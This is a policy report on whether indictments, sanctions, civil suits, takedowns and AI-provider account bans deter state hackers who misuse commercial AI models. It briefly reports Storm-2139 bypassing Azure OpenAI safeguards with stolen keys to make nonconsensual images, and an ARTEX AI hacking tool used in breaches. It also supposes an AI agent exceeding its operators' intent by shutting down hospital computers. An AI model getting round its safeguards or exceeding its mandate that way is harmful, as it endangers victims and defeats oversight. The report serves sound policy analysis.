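### Charges and sanctions up to December 2026

Three searches of news coverage and one of the wider web, up to December 2026, found no case in which a state-affiliated hacker described in a provider's threat report was charged or sanctioned for conduct that included using a commercial AI model. The searches didn't cover court dockets, indictments or sanctions lists, which could contain a case that the press missed. Courts also keep some charges secret. Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026) reports that two defendants'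 names remain under seal in an Ohio indictment over North Korean job fraud.

Some of the people behind banned accounts may face charges for other conduct. Prosecutors charged eight employees of i-Soon, which may be the group OpenAI calls Charcoal Typhoon, about a year after OpenAI closed that group's accounts. The cases, as Fortune (2025) describes them, concern the hacking of dissidents, news organisations, American agencies and universities, not the use of ChatGPT.

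The closest match is the US Treasury's decision on 28 October 2026 to sanction ten people and one organisation over North Korea's remote-job fraud, announced in *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*. According to Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions 10 People and One Entity Over North Korean IT Worker* (2026), the Treasury said the networks had used "artificial intelligence tools", among other methods, to earn and move millions of dollars. The article doesn't identify the tools, their providers or who used them. Several of those sanctioned handled money, including a Russian who allegedly converted nearly $2 million in cryptocurrency for North Korean officials. OpenAI and Anthropic had closed accounts for the same kind of fraud, but those accounts may have belonged to other people.

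### The crime is the break-in

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people for getting into computers without authorisation. In *Two Russian Nationals Working with Russia's Federal Security Service Charged with Global Computer Intrusion Campaign*, the U.S. Justice Department announced charges of this kind against two members of the Callisto Group, who allegedly hacked computers in the United States and allied countries. The alleged crime would have been the same if an AI model had written the phishing emails.

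Asking a model to translate a paper or correct a script is usually legal, even if it breaks the provider's rules. The conversation can still be valuable evidence. It might show that a suspect knew whose network he was entering, or that several people were following a common plan, which would support a conspiracy charge.

Prosecutors could use an existing charge for a break-in that a model helped with, and they wouldn't need to mention AI. An indictment that doesn't mention AI therefore doesn't show that the hackers worked without it, and outsiders might never know whether they used it.

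These cases also take years. The FBI investigated a Chinese group's attempt to enter NASA's network in 2019, and the authorities seized the group's domains in August 2026 (Avcioglu, 2026, *Chinese-backed hackers targeted NASA, Fed, Justice Department, Senate*). By December 2026, only fifteen months had passed since Anthropic detected GTG-1002, so the lack of public charges in that case isn't surprising.

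Using the model can itself be a crime if the hacker does so with a stolen API key, because he has no permission to use the service. This argument is harder to make against someone with his own account. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person who is entitled to information on a computer doesn't violate the hacking law merely by obtaining it for an improper purpose, which makes it difficult to treat a breach of a provider's rules as hacking.

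An account ban might change this. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court found that a company lacked authorisation when it kept using Facebook's site after Facebook had told it to stay away. A provider could argue that a hacker who returns under a false name after a ban is in the same position. The provider would have to show that the hacker was the person it had banned and that he knew about the ban. Even then, the charge would probably add little to a charge of breaking into a ministry.

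### From an account to a defendant

Anthropic can warn a ministry about Midnight Blizzard without knowing who typed the prompts, but a prosecutor has to charge a person or a company. Suppose a provider is 90% sure that an account belongs to a group and, if it does, 60% sure which member was using it. The provider is then only 54% sure that this member wrote a given prompt. That may be enough to close the account, but a prosecutor would need much more evidence, such as travel records, seized devices or a witness.

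Prosecutors don't always need to know which government a hacker works for. In August 2026 the Justice Department charged 17 members of the Mabna Institute, an Iranian organisation, with hacking for the Revolutionary Guards, according to Higher Ed Dive's *DOJ charges 17 in Iran-backed hacking campaign against US colleges, others*. A week later, the Treasury sanctioned several alleged members and linked the group to a different agency, Iran's intelligence ministry (The Hacker News' *U.S. Sanctions Iran-Linked Hackers Behind Critical Infrastructure Breaches* (2026)). Both may be right, since a researcher at the security company Check Point describes Mabna as a contractor that sells to whoever pays. A charge of unauthorised access can succeed whichever agency was the customer, but a diplomat complaining to Tehran needs to know more about the government's role.

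Official statements can also go further than the evidence. When the Justice Department announced that it had seized the domains used by the group behind the NASA attempt, it described the Senate, the Federal Reserve and NASA as victims. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later* that the department then changed "victims" to "targets" and said the hackers had breached only some of them. The department could easily correct a press release, but at a trial a defence lawyer would have used the error to question the rest of the case. Anthropic's count of the organisations that GTG-20006 targeted leaves a similar doubt.

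Some of the evidence may be secret. Spies may know who uses an account because they have access to the suspect's network, and presenting that evidence in court would expose their source. American judges can let prosecutors substitute summaries for classified documents. But if the defendant needs the originals for a fair trial, the government may have to choose between revealing them and dropping the charge. Providers have a smaller version of this problem, because a defence lawyer could ask their investigators to explain how they linked the accounts.

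Secrecy matters less if the suspect is unlikely ever to appear in court. A grand jury hears only the prosecutor's side and can indict on probable cause, which is roughly a reasonable basis for believing the person committed the crime. A conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Prosecutors can therefore indict an officer in Beijing without expecting to show a jury the evidence, though they should still have enough to win at trial if he is ever arrested.

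### Charged, but not convicted

The United States has no extradition treaty with China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and Russia's constitution forbids handing over its citizens. American federal courts don't begin a criminal trial without the defendant. An indictment of someone who stays in one of these countries can therefore remain untested in court for years.

| Accused | Charges | Known result |
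|---|---|---|
| Officers of the Chinese army | Five people in 2014 | No arrests |
| Alleged members of APT31, a Chinese group | Seven people in 2024 | No arrests |
| i-Soon employees, police officers and freelancers | Twelve people in 2025 | No arrests |
| Alleged members of the Mabna Institute | 17 people in 2026, nine of whom prosecutors had charged by 2018 | $10 million reward for information on where five of them are |
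| Alleged helper of two Russian-backed groups | Two indictments | Extradited to the United States |
| Helpers of North Korean job fraud | Several American cases | Guilty pleas and prison sentences |

In the 2014 case, the United States charged foreign government hackers with economic espionage for the first time. Prosecutors accused the five officers of breaking into American metal, nuclear and solar companies and a trade union. In the APT31 case, they described about fourteen years of hacking against companies, politicians and critics of China. These indictments named the defendants and described their methods and victims in far more detail than most threat reports do, but no jury has decided whether the allegations are true.

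Behzad Mesri, one of the defendants in the Mabna case, had already been charged in 2017 with trying to extort $6 million from the television company HBO. By August 2026 the Treasury had sanctioned him three times. The State Department is still offering a reward for information on where he is.

The woman in the table, Victoria Dubranova, is a Ukrainian whom prosecutors accuse of taking part in attacks on critical infrastructure in support of Russia. The U.S. Justice Department's *Justice Department Announces Actions to Combat Two Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Criminal Hacking* says she had been extradited and was in American custody when the department announced the second indictment. Like Karim Baratov in the Yahoo case, she was in a country willing to extradite her, which made a trial possible.

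### The helpers in America

North Korea's job fraud gives prosecutors an unusual advantage because part of it has to happen in the United States. An employer mails a laptop to the new employee's supposed home, where a helper connects it to the internet and installs software that lets the North Korean control it from abroad. A house with many such laptops is called a laptop farm.

In an analysis quoted by Help Net Security, CrowdStrike says these farms solve problems that are "physical, financial, and legal". The workers can use ChatGPT to write a résumé, but they need the farms to receive company equipment and get past checks on their location and identity.

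In November 2025 five men admitted helping such workers get hired. In April 2026 a court sentenced two New Jersey men to prison, one for nine years and the other for nearly eight, for a scheme that earned North Korea $5 million. By October authorities had arrested two more men, one from Pennsylvania and one from Texas, on charges of wire fraud, money laundering and identity theft. Prosecutors say the two men helped earn about $3 million from about 70 companies between 2019 and July 2025. Ten other defendants in the case are in China.

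The FBI also searched more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas in September and seized about 187 laptops and other devices. Such raids can stop the work even if nobody at the address goes to prison. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million*, reports that the Justice Department didn't say whether the Texas searches were connected to the two arrests.

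The available reports on these prosecutions don't mention AI, so the cases aren't about misuse of a model. The arrests still affect a part of the scheme that an account ban can't. A banned worker can switch models, but he may find it harder to replace someone in Pennsylvania who looks after his laptops and now risks prison.

Hackers usually need less help abroad than these workers, because nobody has to send them a laptop. The closest equivalent might be a reseller who provides accounts or a person who passes identity checks for them. The FBI says North Korean operatives already pay Americans to appear on camera and verify fake identities. If a hacker used such a person to open an AI account, police could use the provider's records to find and arrest that person. Prosecutors would still have to show that the helper knowingly took part in a crime.

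### Microsoft's lawsuit over stolen access

A provider can also sue. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia over stolen access to its Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses use OpenAI's models. Microsoft later named the group Storm-2139. It alleged that the group had collected customers' API keys, built software to get around the service's safeguards and provided access to others. Some of those users made sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

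Microsoft brought the suit under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, copyright law and racketeering law, among others. It could file without knowing the defendants' names, and the court let it seize a website central to the operation. According to Microsoft, the seizure interrupted the service and helped its investigators learn more about the people behind it.

In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States but wouldn't name them because of possible criminal investigations. It was preparing to refer members of the group to American and foreign police. Those steps didn't establish that anyone was liable or guilty. The searches described above didn't cover the suit's later history, so its final outcome and the result of any referrals remain unconfirmed.

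Microsoft described Storm-2139 as a criminal network and didn't accuse it of working for a government. A similar civil suit could work against state-affiliated hackers who steal API keys, because the provider is then a victim and can ask a court to act against the servers they use. A civil claim also needs less proof than a criminal charge. The provider only has to show that its claim is more likely true than not, and it may win by default if the defendants never answer. But a Russian officer can ignore a Virginia court's judgment as easily as an indictment, unless he has property the court can reach.

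### What governments can do without a trial

Governments have other tools that don't require a conviction. Each needs something different from the provider.

| Tool | What a provider can contribute | Known use over AI misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Records tying a person or company to the activity | The October 2026 sanctions mention AI tools; no known sanctions on a hacker from a threat report |
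| Public attribution | Evidence that officials can check and defend | American agencies have accused Chinese AI companies of copying models |
| Seizure of infrastructure | Server addresses, domains and records for a court | Microsoft's civil seizure from Storm-2139; no known government seizure over state hackers' use of hosted models |
| Arrest abroad | Records that support a charge against a named person | No known case of a state hacker |
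| Diplomacy | An account that one government can show another | A US–China channel exists, but no public use over hacking is known |

#### Sanctions

Sanctions freeze the US property of those listed and generally forbid Americans to deal with them, as CBS News' *Treasury sanctions 10 North Koreans and Russians over IT worker fraud scheme* explains. Listing a hacker would turn an American AI provider's voluntary ban into a legal obligation. That obligation would also apply to American cloud companies and payment services that had never seen the provider's evidence.

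The obligation is only useful if companies can recognise the sanctioned person. A hacker who opens an account under another name can still avoid detection, and a Chinese model provider may have no reason to refuse him. Sanctions may have more effect on a contractor who wants foreign customers or on the people who move a group's money. The October action concentrated on such people, and Australia and the European Union announced related sanctions that month.

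#### Public attribution

American officials have been more willing to accuse companies of copying AI models than to blame a government for a particular AI-assisted break-in. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accused Chinese AI companies of a "systematic" effort to copy American models, CyberScoop reported. The advisory officially attributes AI misuse to those companies, but it is not about hacking by spies.

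The American government had already linked Midnight Blizzard to the SVR, as CNA (2026) noted. If officials accepted Anthropic's link between its Claude users and that group, they could blame the SVR without identifying the individual users. They would still have to decide whether Anthropic's evidence was strong enough for them to adopt its conclusion as their own.

The clearest recent test involves ARTEX, the free AI hacking tool that the FBI warned about in November. On 4 December the New York Times reported that officials suspected China-linked hackers of using it to breach American agencies, including networks used by the CIA and FBI, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. The Chinese embassy denied the accusation. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* notes that the FBI's alert did not link ARTEX to these breaches or attribute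 them to China. The public accusation therefore rests on unnamed officials, with little evidence that China could answer or other governments could check.

Microsoft blamed a China-aligned group for another ARTEX campaign, which tried to enter more than 2,250 customer environments, and CrowdStrike says a Chinese espionage group used the tool against over 200 organisations, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. These are the companies' judgements, not official accusations. The South Korean gang whose members police arrested in 2026 had also mostly used ARTEX, so people who use the tool have been arrested when police could reach them.

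Providers may have less evidence to contribute in such cases than in GTG-1002's. ARTEX can connect to Claude and OpenAI's models, but Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' servers that analysts examined, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). American investigators can ask a court to make an American provider hand over its records. They have much less power over a company in China, and if the hacker runs an open-weight model himself, no provider has any records.

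#### Seizures and travel

Authorities can seize only infrastructure that a court or a cooperating government can reach. QTFY, the Chinese group that had tried to enter NASA's network, allegedly ran one system that infected vulnerable devices and another that sent attackers' traffic through them. American authorities seized three domains and disabled both systems, Avcioglu reports. The FBI had to give a court an affidavit but didn't have to arrest anyone first.

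ARTEX would be harder to stop this way, because seizing one hacker's server could interrupt his attack but would not prevent others from downloading the tool. Its developer removed the original code from the internet on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a paid version remained available. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet.

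An indictment can also put a hacker at risk of arrest abroad. In July 2025, at the request of the United States, Italian police in Milan arrested Xu Zewei, whom American prosecutors accuse of hacking for China's Ministry of State Security. An AI provider's records could support a similar charge if they identified the person using the account. Such a charge could harm a student in Changsha who hopes to study or work abroad much more than an officer who never leaves Russia.

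#### The channel with China

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, along with a wider dialogue on advanced AI, Axios reported. A government could use such a channel to ask the other side to investigate an attack or restrain a contractor. The AI provider would first have to give its own government an account of the evidence that officials could share without revealing how the company detects hackers.

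The ARTEX accusations suggest how limited that request might be. China's embassy denied responsibility for the breaches and called for more international dialogue and new rules on AI and cybersecurity. President Trump played down the spying, telling Fox News, "We spy on China, they spy on us," and adding that he thought America did it better.

The two governments might agree on what to do when an AI system goes further than its operators intended, though neither is likely to promise to stop spying. If an agent sent to copy a ministry's email started shutting down hospital computers, for example, both governments could have reason to talk quickly. The channel would be much less useful for persuading either side to give up an operation that was going as planned.

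## What indictments, agreements and takedowns have done elsewhere

No published study seems to have measured whether closing AI accounts deters state-affiliated hackers. Researchers would need to know how often banned groups come back and what similar groups do when they are not banned, and providers have published neither. The closest evidence comes from an agreement between the United States and China, criminal charges against Chinese hackers, police action against people who sell online attacks, and the removal of fake accounts from social media.

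### The agreement of September 2015

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack to steal trade secrets for the benefit of their own companies, or knowingly help anyone else to do so. The agreement wasn't legally binding, and it left both sides free to spy for political and military purposes.

The 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi followed sixteen months of American pressure. Prosecutors had charged five Chinese army officers in May 2014. Three months later they charged a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, over the theft of military aircraft designs, and he later pleaded guilty. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions against hackers, and shortly before Xi's visit news reports said the administration was preparing to impose them on Chinese companies.

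The main count of Chinese hacking is *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the security company FireEye, which reviewed its records on 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. It found that these groups had broken into victims' networks 262 times between early 2013 and mid-2016, including 182 times in the United States. According to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016), the monthly figure fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its promise.

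But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement can't have started it, though it may have helped to keep the numbers low. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit, possibly because China wanted to avoid embarrassment.

### Why the intrusions fell

The first indictment fits the dates better, since it came just before the decline, but so do several changes inside China. Xi had taken charge of a new committee on internet security in February 2014, and his anti-corruption campaign was targeting officials and soldiers who used state resources for their own purposes. Some of the intrusions that stopped may have been freelance work that Xi wanted to end anyway. The army's largest reorganisation of its hacking units came only at the end of 2015, too late to have started the decline.

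FireEye credits a mixture of Chinese reforms, American pressure and public exposure, without estimating the share of each. It had an interest in crediting exposure, because its own 2013 report on a Chinese army unit was one of the best-known examples. But it does describe one group that had relied on the same tools since 2009 and began replacing them after somebody published a report on one of them in late 2014. The group kept hacking and still used some of the exposed tools. A provider's threat report might likewise make a group spend time on new tools without persuading it to stop.

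Another possibility is that the hackers got better at hiding. Goldsmith and Williams (2018), in *The Failure of the United States’ Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, consider this and Xi's reforms the more likely explanations. FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, mostly through its own customers and investigations. If the 72 groups became stealthier, or handed their work to groups that FireEye didn't know, its count would fall even if China was stealing as much as before. Victims often discover break-ins years later, so a recount could help settle this. If it added many intrusions from 2015 and 2016 but few from 2013, that would support the idea that the hackers had got better at hiding.

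FireEye's monthly chart also appears to count every compromise active in a given month. If so, it counts a six-month compromise six times, and its figures would fall if hackers either broke in less often or stayed for less time.

There is no good comparison group either, because FireEye reports the decline for the United States and 25 other countries together. If American threats caused the decline, one would expect it to be steeper in the United States than elsewhere, but FireEye doesn't publish the separate trends needed to check this.

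Some of the hacking may have moved to other countries. In Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US* (2016), a researcher at the Russian security company Kaspersky described a flurry of new attacks on Russia, India, Japan and South Korea by groups using Chinese-language tools. One of them, APT15, also known as Vixen Panda, had apparently stopped attacking American energy companies and turned to governments in Russia and the former Soviet republics. Kaspersky probably sees Russian victims more clearly than American ones, but APT15 certainly remained active. Ten years later, OpenAI was banning accounts that used related infrastructure.

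China's promise was also unusually easy to keep, because it covered only one kind of spying and that kind was vaguely defined. FireEye often couldn't tell whether stolen data, such as plans for navigation technology, was for a company or for the army. Goldsmith and Williams doubt that the two governments ever agreed on what the promise meant.

The pressure of 2014 and 2015 may well have partly worked, but very little of it resembles an account ban. China faced sanctions on its companies and an awkward state visit, and it risks neither when Anthropic closes some accounts. The targets in recent threat reports also include many ministries, embassies and defence companies, which no government has promised to stop spying on.

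### Whether charging hackers works

By the end of 2018 the United States had charged several more groups of Chinese hackers, and Goldsmith and Williams called the strategy "a magnificent failure". The accused lose some privacy and the freedom to travel, but Goldsmith and Williams think this is far too little to outweigh stolen secrets worth billions of dollars. Some of the thefts in the 2017 and 2018 indictments took place after Xi's promise, and American officials said that commercial theft had picked up again.

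They also think charges can do harm. When the United States publicises huge losses and punishes almost nobody, other governments may conclude that it can't or won't retaliate. A threat report could have the same effect if it describes a serious theft and the only response it reports is a closed account.

Lawfare had published a similar warning the day after the 2014 charges, saying they could work only if the United States kept up its resolve. When Goldsmith and Williams wrote, the United States had not yet used its 2015 sanctions powers against China for commercial hacking. According to a Washington Post report they cite, the Treasury secretary had blocked one proposal for such sanctions in order to protect trade talks. So the record may be better evidence of what happens when the United States doesn't carry out its threats than of what charges could do alongside real sanctions.

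Some of their evidence is also weaker than it looks. They count the theft of more than 300 million passport numbers from the Marriott hotel chain, part of which happened after the agreement. But a list of travellers is more useful to an intelligence service than to a rival hotel company, and Xi hadn't promised to stop ordinary espionage. The same applies to the theft from the credit agency Equifax, whose hackers the United States charged in 2020. Williams called those charges a "hopelessly anemic response" in Brookings' *The Dubious Strategy of Indicting the Chinese Equifax Hackers*. The charges didn't end the theft, but they could still have reduced it.

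The strategy's defenders mostly answer that charges were never meant to work alone. A Justice Department official told an audience in January 2019 that charges were one piece of a larger puzzle, according to FCW's *DOJ official says 'name and shame' is one piece of the puzzle* (2019). John Carlin, who oversaw the early cases, also describes charges as part of a package. This is reasonable, but it makes them almost impossible to evaluate, because it's hard to tell from a package's success which part of it mattered.

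Hinck and Maurer take a middle position in *What's the Point of Charging Foreign State-Linked Hackers?* (2019). They counted 24 cases against 93 foreign nationals since 2013, including some for online influence campaigns. According to *Persistent Enforcement* (2020), the defendants in such cases came from China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and Syria. Hinck and Maurer agree that the charges have not hurt governments enough to make them stop. They see more promise in disruption, particularly of contractors and freelancers. These hackers may decide that government work isn't worth the risk of arrest in any of the more than 100 countries with US extradition treaties. A government might also drop a contractor whom an indictment has exposed.

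They concede that this is hard to check because almost no one has followed what the accused did next. They also expect each new indictment to have less effect than the last as governments get used to them. In *Evolutions in the U.S. Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, Bund (2020) compares the charges against Chinese soldiers in 2014 and 2020. He thinks the United States now uses indictments for several separate aims and for audiences beyond China's leaders.

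A threat report can also inform victims and persuade allies, which are worthwhile aims, but neither deters the hacker. The disruption that Hinck and Maurer hope for depends on naming him, so a contractor whose accounts Anthropic has closed under a label like GTG-1002 can still travel to Italy.

### Shutting down sellers of denial-of-service attacks

Researchers have measured the effects of losing a service much more carefully in the market for denial-of-service attacks, which has little to do with governments. These attacks flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites known as booters sell them for about $10 to $20 a month, often to young people who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. The attacks leave traces across the internet, so researchers can count them before and after the police act.

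In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues counted weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, using decoy machines that booters mistake for servers they can misuse. From these counts, they estimated how many attacks to expect given the long-term trend and the time of year. They found five periods when the actual number was significantly lower.

| Event | Fall in attacks | How long it lasted |
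|---|---|---|
| A hacking forum closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| A court sentences a man over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down one large booter, Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Courts sentence the makers of Mirai, an attack tool, autumn 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

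The researchers have little confidence in the large figure for Mirai, because other events may have disrupted the market at the same time and the effect varied greatly between countries. They conclude that court cases have no consistent effect. Action against many sellers at once had a larger effect than action against one, presumably because customers had fewer other sellers to turn to.

The researchers found the dips first and then matched them to events. With so many police actions to choose from, some matches could be coincidences, and the researchers do not claim to have proved cause. Differences between countries make coincidence less likely. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks fell in the United States and much of Europe but not clearly in Russia. They more than doubled, apparently in revenge, in the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), which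 examined traffic at a major internet exchange and two internet providers, also found a temporary fall after the FBI's action, though one seller was quickly back at a new address.

A cheaper measure had a more lasting effect. For six months from December 2017, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google adverts warning people who searched for booters that such attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American ones grew faster than before. This comparison is better evidence than a dip in one country's attacks alone. Collier and colleagues think the adverts worked on newcomers who had believed that booters were more or less legal. A GRU officer already knows that his hacking is illegal, so warning him would achieve nothing.

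### Back in a day or two

In December 2022 the police tried again on a larger scale. The FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then working, and the authorities arrested seven people. In May 2023 the FBI seized 13 more addresses, belonging to 11 booters, nine of which it had already targeted in December. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) tracked the results in *Assessing the Aftermath* with help from the police, who redirected visitors from the seized sites to a page the researchers ran.

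| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Typical time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Fall in attacks | 20–40%, for six weeks at most | No clear fall |

Four sets of attack data show this pattern, though one showed a clear fall only in the kind of attack that booters usually sell. Even the first fall may be partly seasonal. Attacks often drop around Christmas, and two of the four sources also recorded a significant drop in December 2021, when there was no takedown. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper limit. The two largest booters, which accounted for over half of the attacks that sellers reported, survived both rounds.

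The booters' new sites attracted 80–90% fewer visitors than the old ones had, because customers didn't know the new addresses or no longer trusted the sellers. The NCA had added to the distrust by setting up fake booters that collected registrations and then displayed a warning. Twenty-three of the sellers hit in December never came back, and one told his customers that the income was too risky. The earlier measure of access would show almost no effect on a booter that returned after two days in December and stayed up until May, since it was online for about 99% of the time between the seizures.

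A ban wouldn't do most of this damage to a hacker, because he doesn't need customers to find him again, as a seller does. He can open a new Claude account and continue where he left off. Criminals who resell stolen access to AI models do depend on customers and on a reputation for reliability, so seizing their sites, as Microsoft did with Storm-2139, or setting up fake ones might hurt them in the same way.

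### When PayPal closed the accounts

Account bans by a private company have also hurt these sellers. PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, and many sellers switched to Bitcoin. Collier and colleagues cite research on vDOS, then one of the largest booters, which found that only 11% of its PayPal customers switched too. The sellers' revenue fell, though vDOS probably stayed profitable until police arrested its operators.

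PayPal's ban hurt because Bitcoin was a poor substitute, and many customers evidently didn't want to learn to use it. Forcing a hacker to use a weaker model is similar, and the effect also depends on how much trouble he is willing to take. Someone whose job is to read a ministry's email will keep trying for longer than someone who wants to win a video game.

### Spamouflage

The nearest parallel to repeated bans on a state's own operators is the effort to remove Spamouflage, a network of fake accounts that spreads Chinese government propaganda. The analysis company Graphika named it in 2019. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter have been removing its accounts since then, and its operators have kept making new ones. In August 2023 Meta, which owns Facebook, announced that it had removed about 7,700 accounts and more than 900 pages. It had found the network on more than 50 platforms and linked it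 to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. In 2024 OpenAI reported that accounts tied to the network had also been using its models, and closed those accounts.

The removals didn't deter whoever was paying for the network. They may have kept its audience small, since an account that disappears after a few weeks has little time to gain followers. Google said it disrupted more than 50,000 instances of the network's activity in 2022, and that most of the YouTube channels had no subscribers when it closed them. But the posts were often clumsy and repetitive, and might have failed even without the removals. Nobody has compared similar accounts that stayed up with ones that came down, so the effect of the removals on the network's reach is unknown.

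Even if removals did limit Spamouflage's reach, that effect wouldn't carry over to hackers, whose accounts don't need followers. Once set up, a new account is as useful to a hacker as an old one, unless the provider restricts what new accounts can do. Spamouflage's persistence is still relevant to hacking, because a government that pays people to open accounts can keep going despite thousands of closures a year, even when the accounts achieve very little.

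### People, replacements and governments

| Case | Did it reach people or only tools? | How easily could they replace what they lost? | What did a government stand to lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American pressure on China, 2014–15 | People: charges and threatened sanctions | They kept their tools | Trade and a successful summit |
| Charges against Chinese hackers, 2017–18 | Named people, but few arrests | They kept their tools | Some embarrassment |
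| Booter takedowns, 2018 and 2022 | Both: arrests and seized sites | New sites within days for many, but customers didn't follow | Nothing |
| Booter takedown, May 2023 | Mainly tools | All back, typically within two days | Nothing |
| PayPal's closures | Tools | Bitcoin, which few customers adopted | Nothing |
| Spamouflage removals | Tools | New accounts, continually | Very little |
| AI account bans on state hackers | Tools | New accounts, other providers or open-weight models | Very little |

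The largest fall, about 90%, came in the only case where a government had much to lose. The evidence of cause is also weakest there, because one security company counted the intrusions and too many things changed at once. The booter studies provide much stronger evidence, but they involve small businesses and teenagers, who are easier to discourage than soldiers. They therefore don't justify confidence that similar measures would cause a 90% fall in intrusions by state hackers.

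Arrests may explain some of the difference between the two recent booter takedowns, since the first included seven arrests and the second was mainly a seizure of web addresses. But the second was also much smaller, and the sellers had learned from the first. Sellers whose addresses had been seized twice typically had a newly registered one working within an hour. The least committed sellers had already left, so the police were dealing with people who had shown they would come back.

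A provider that bans the same groups year after year may see something similar. Freelancers and the curious might drop out after the first or second closure, and the provider could fairly count them as deterred. Those who remained would have salaries, spare accounts and orders to continue. Bans could therefore have deterred some people even if most of the remaining groups kept returning, and a fall in the number of banned groups wouldn't prove that the serious ones had stopped.
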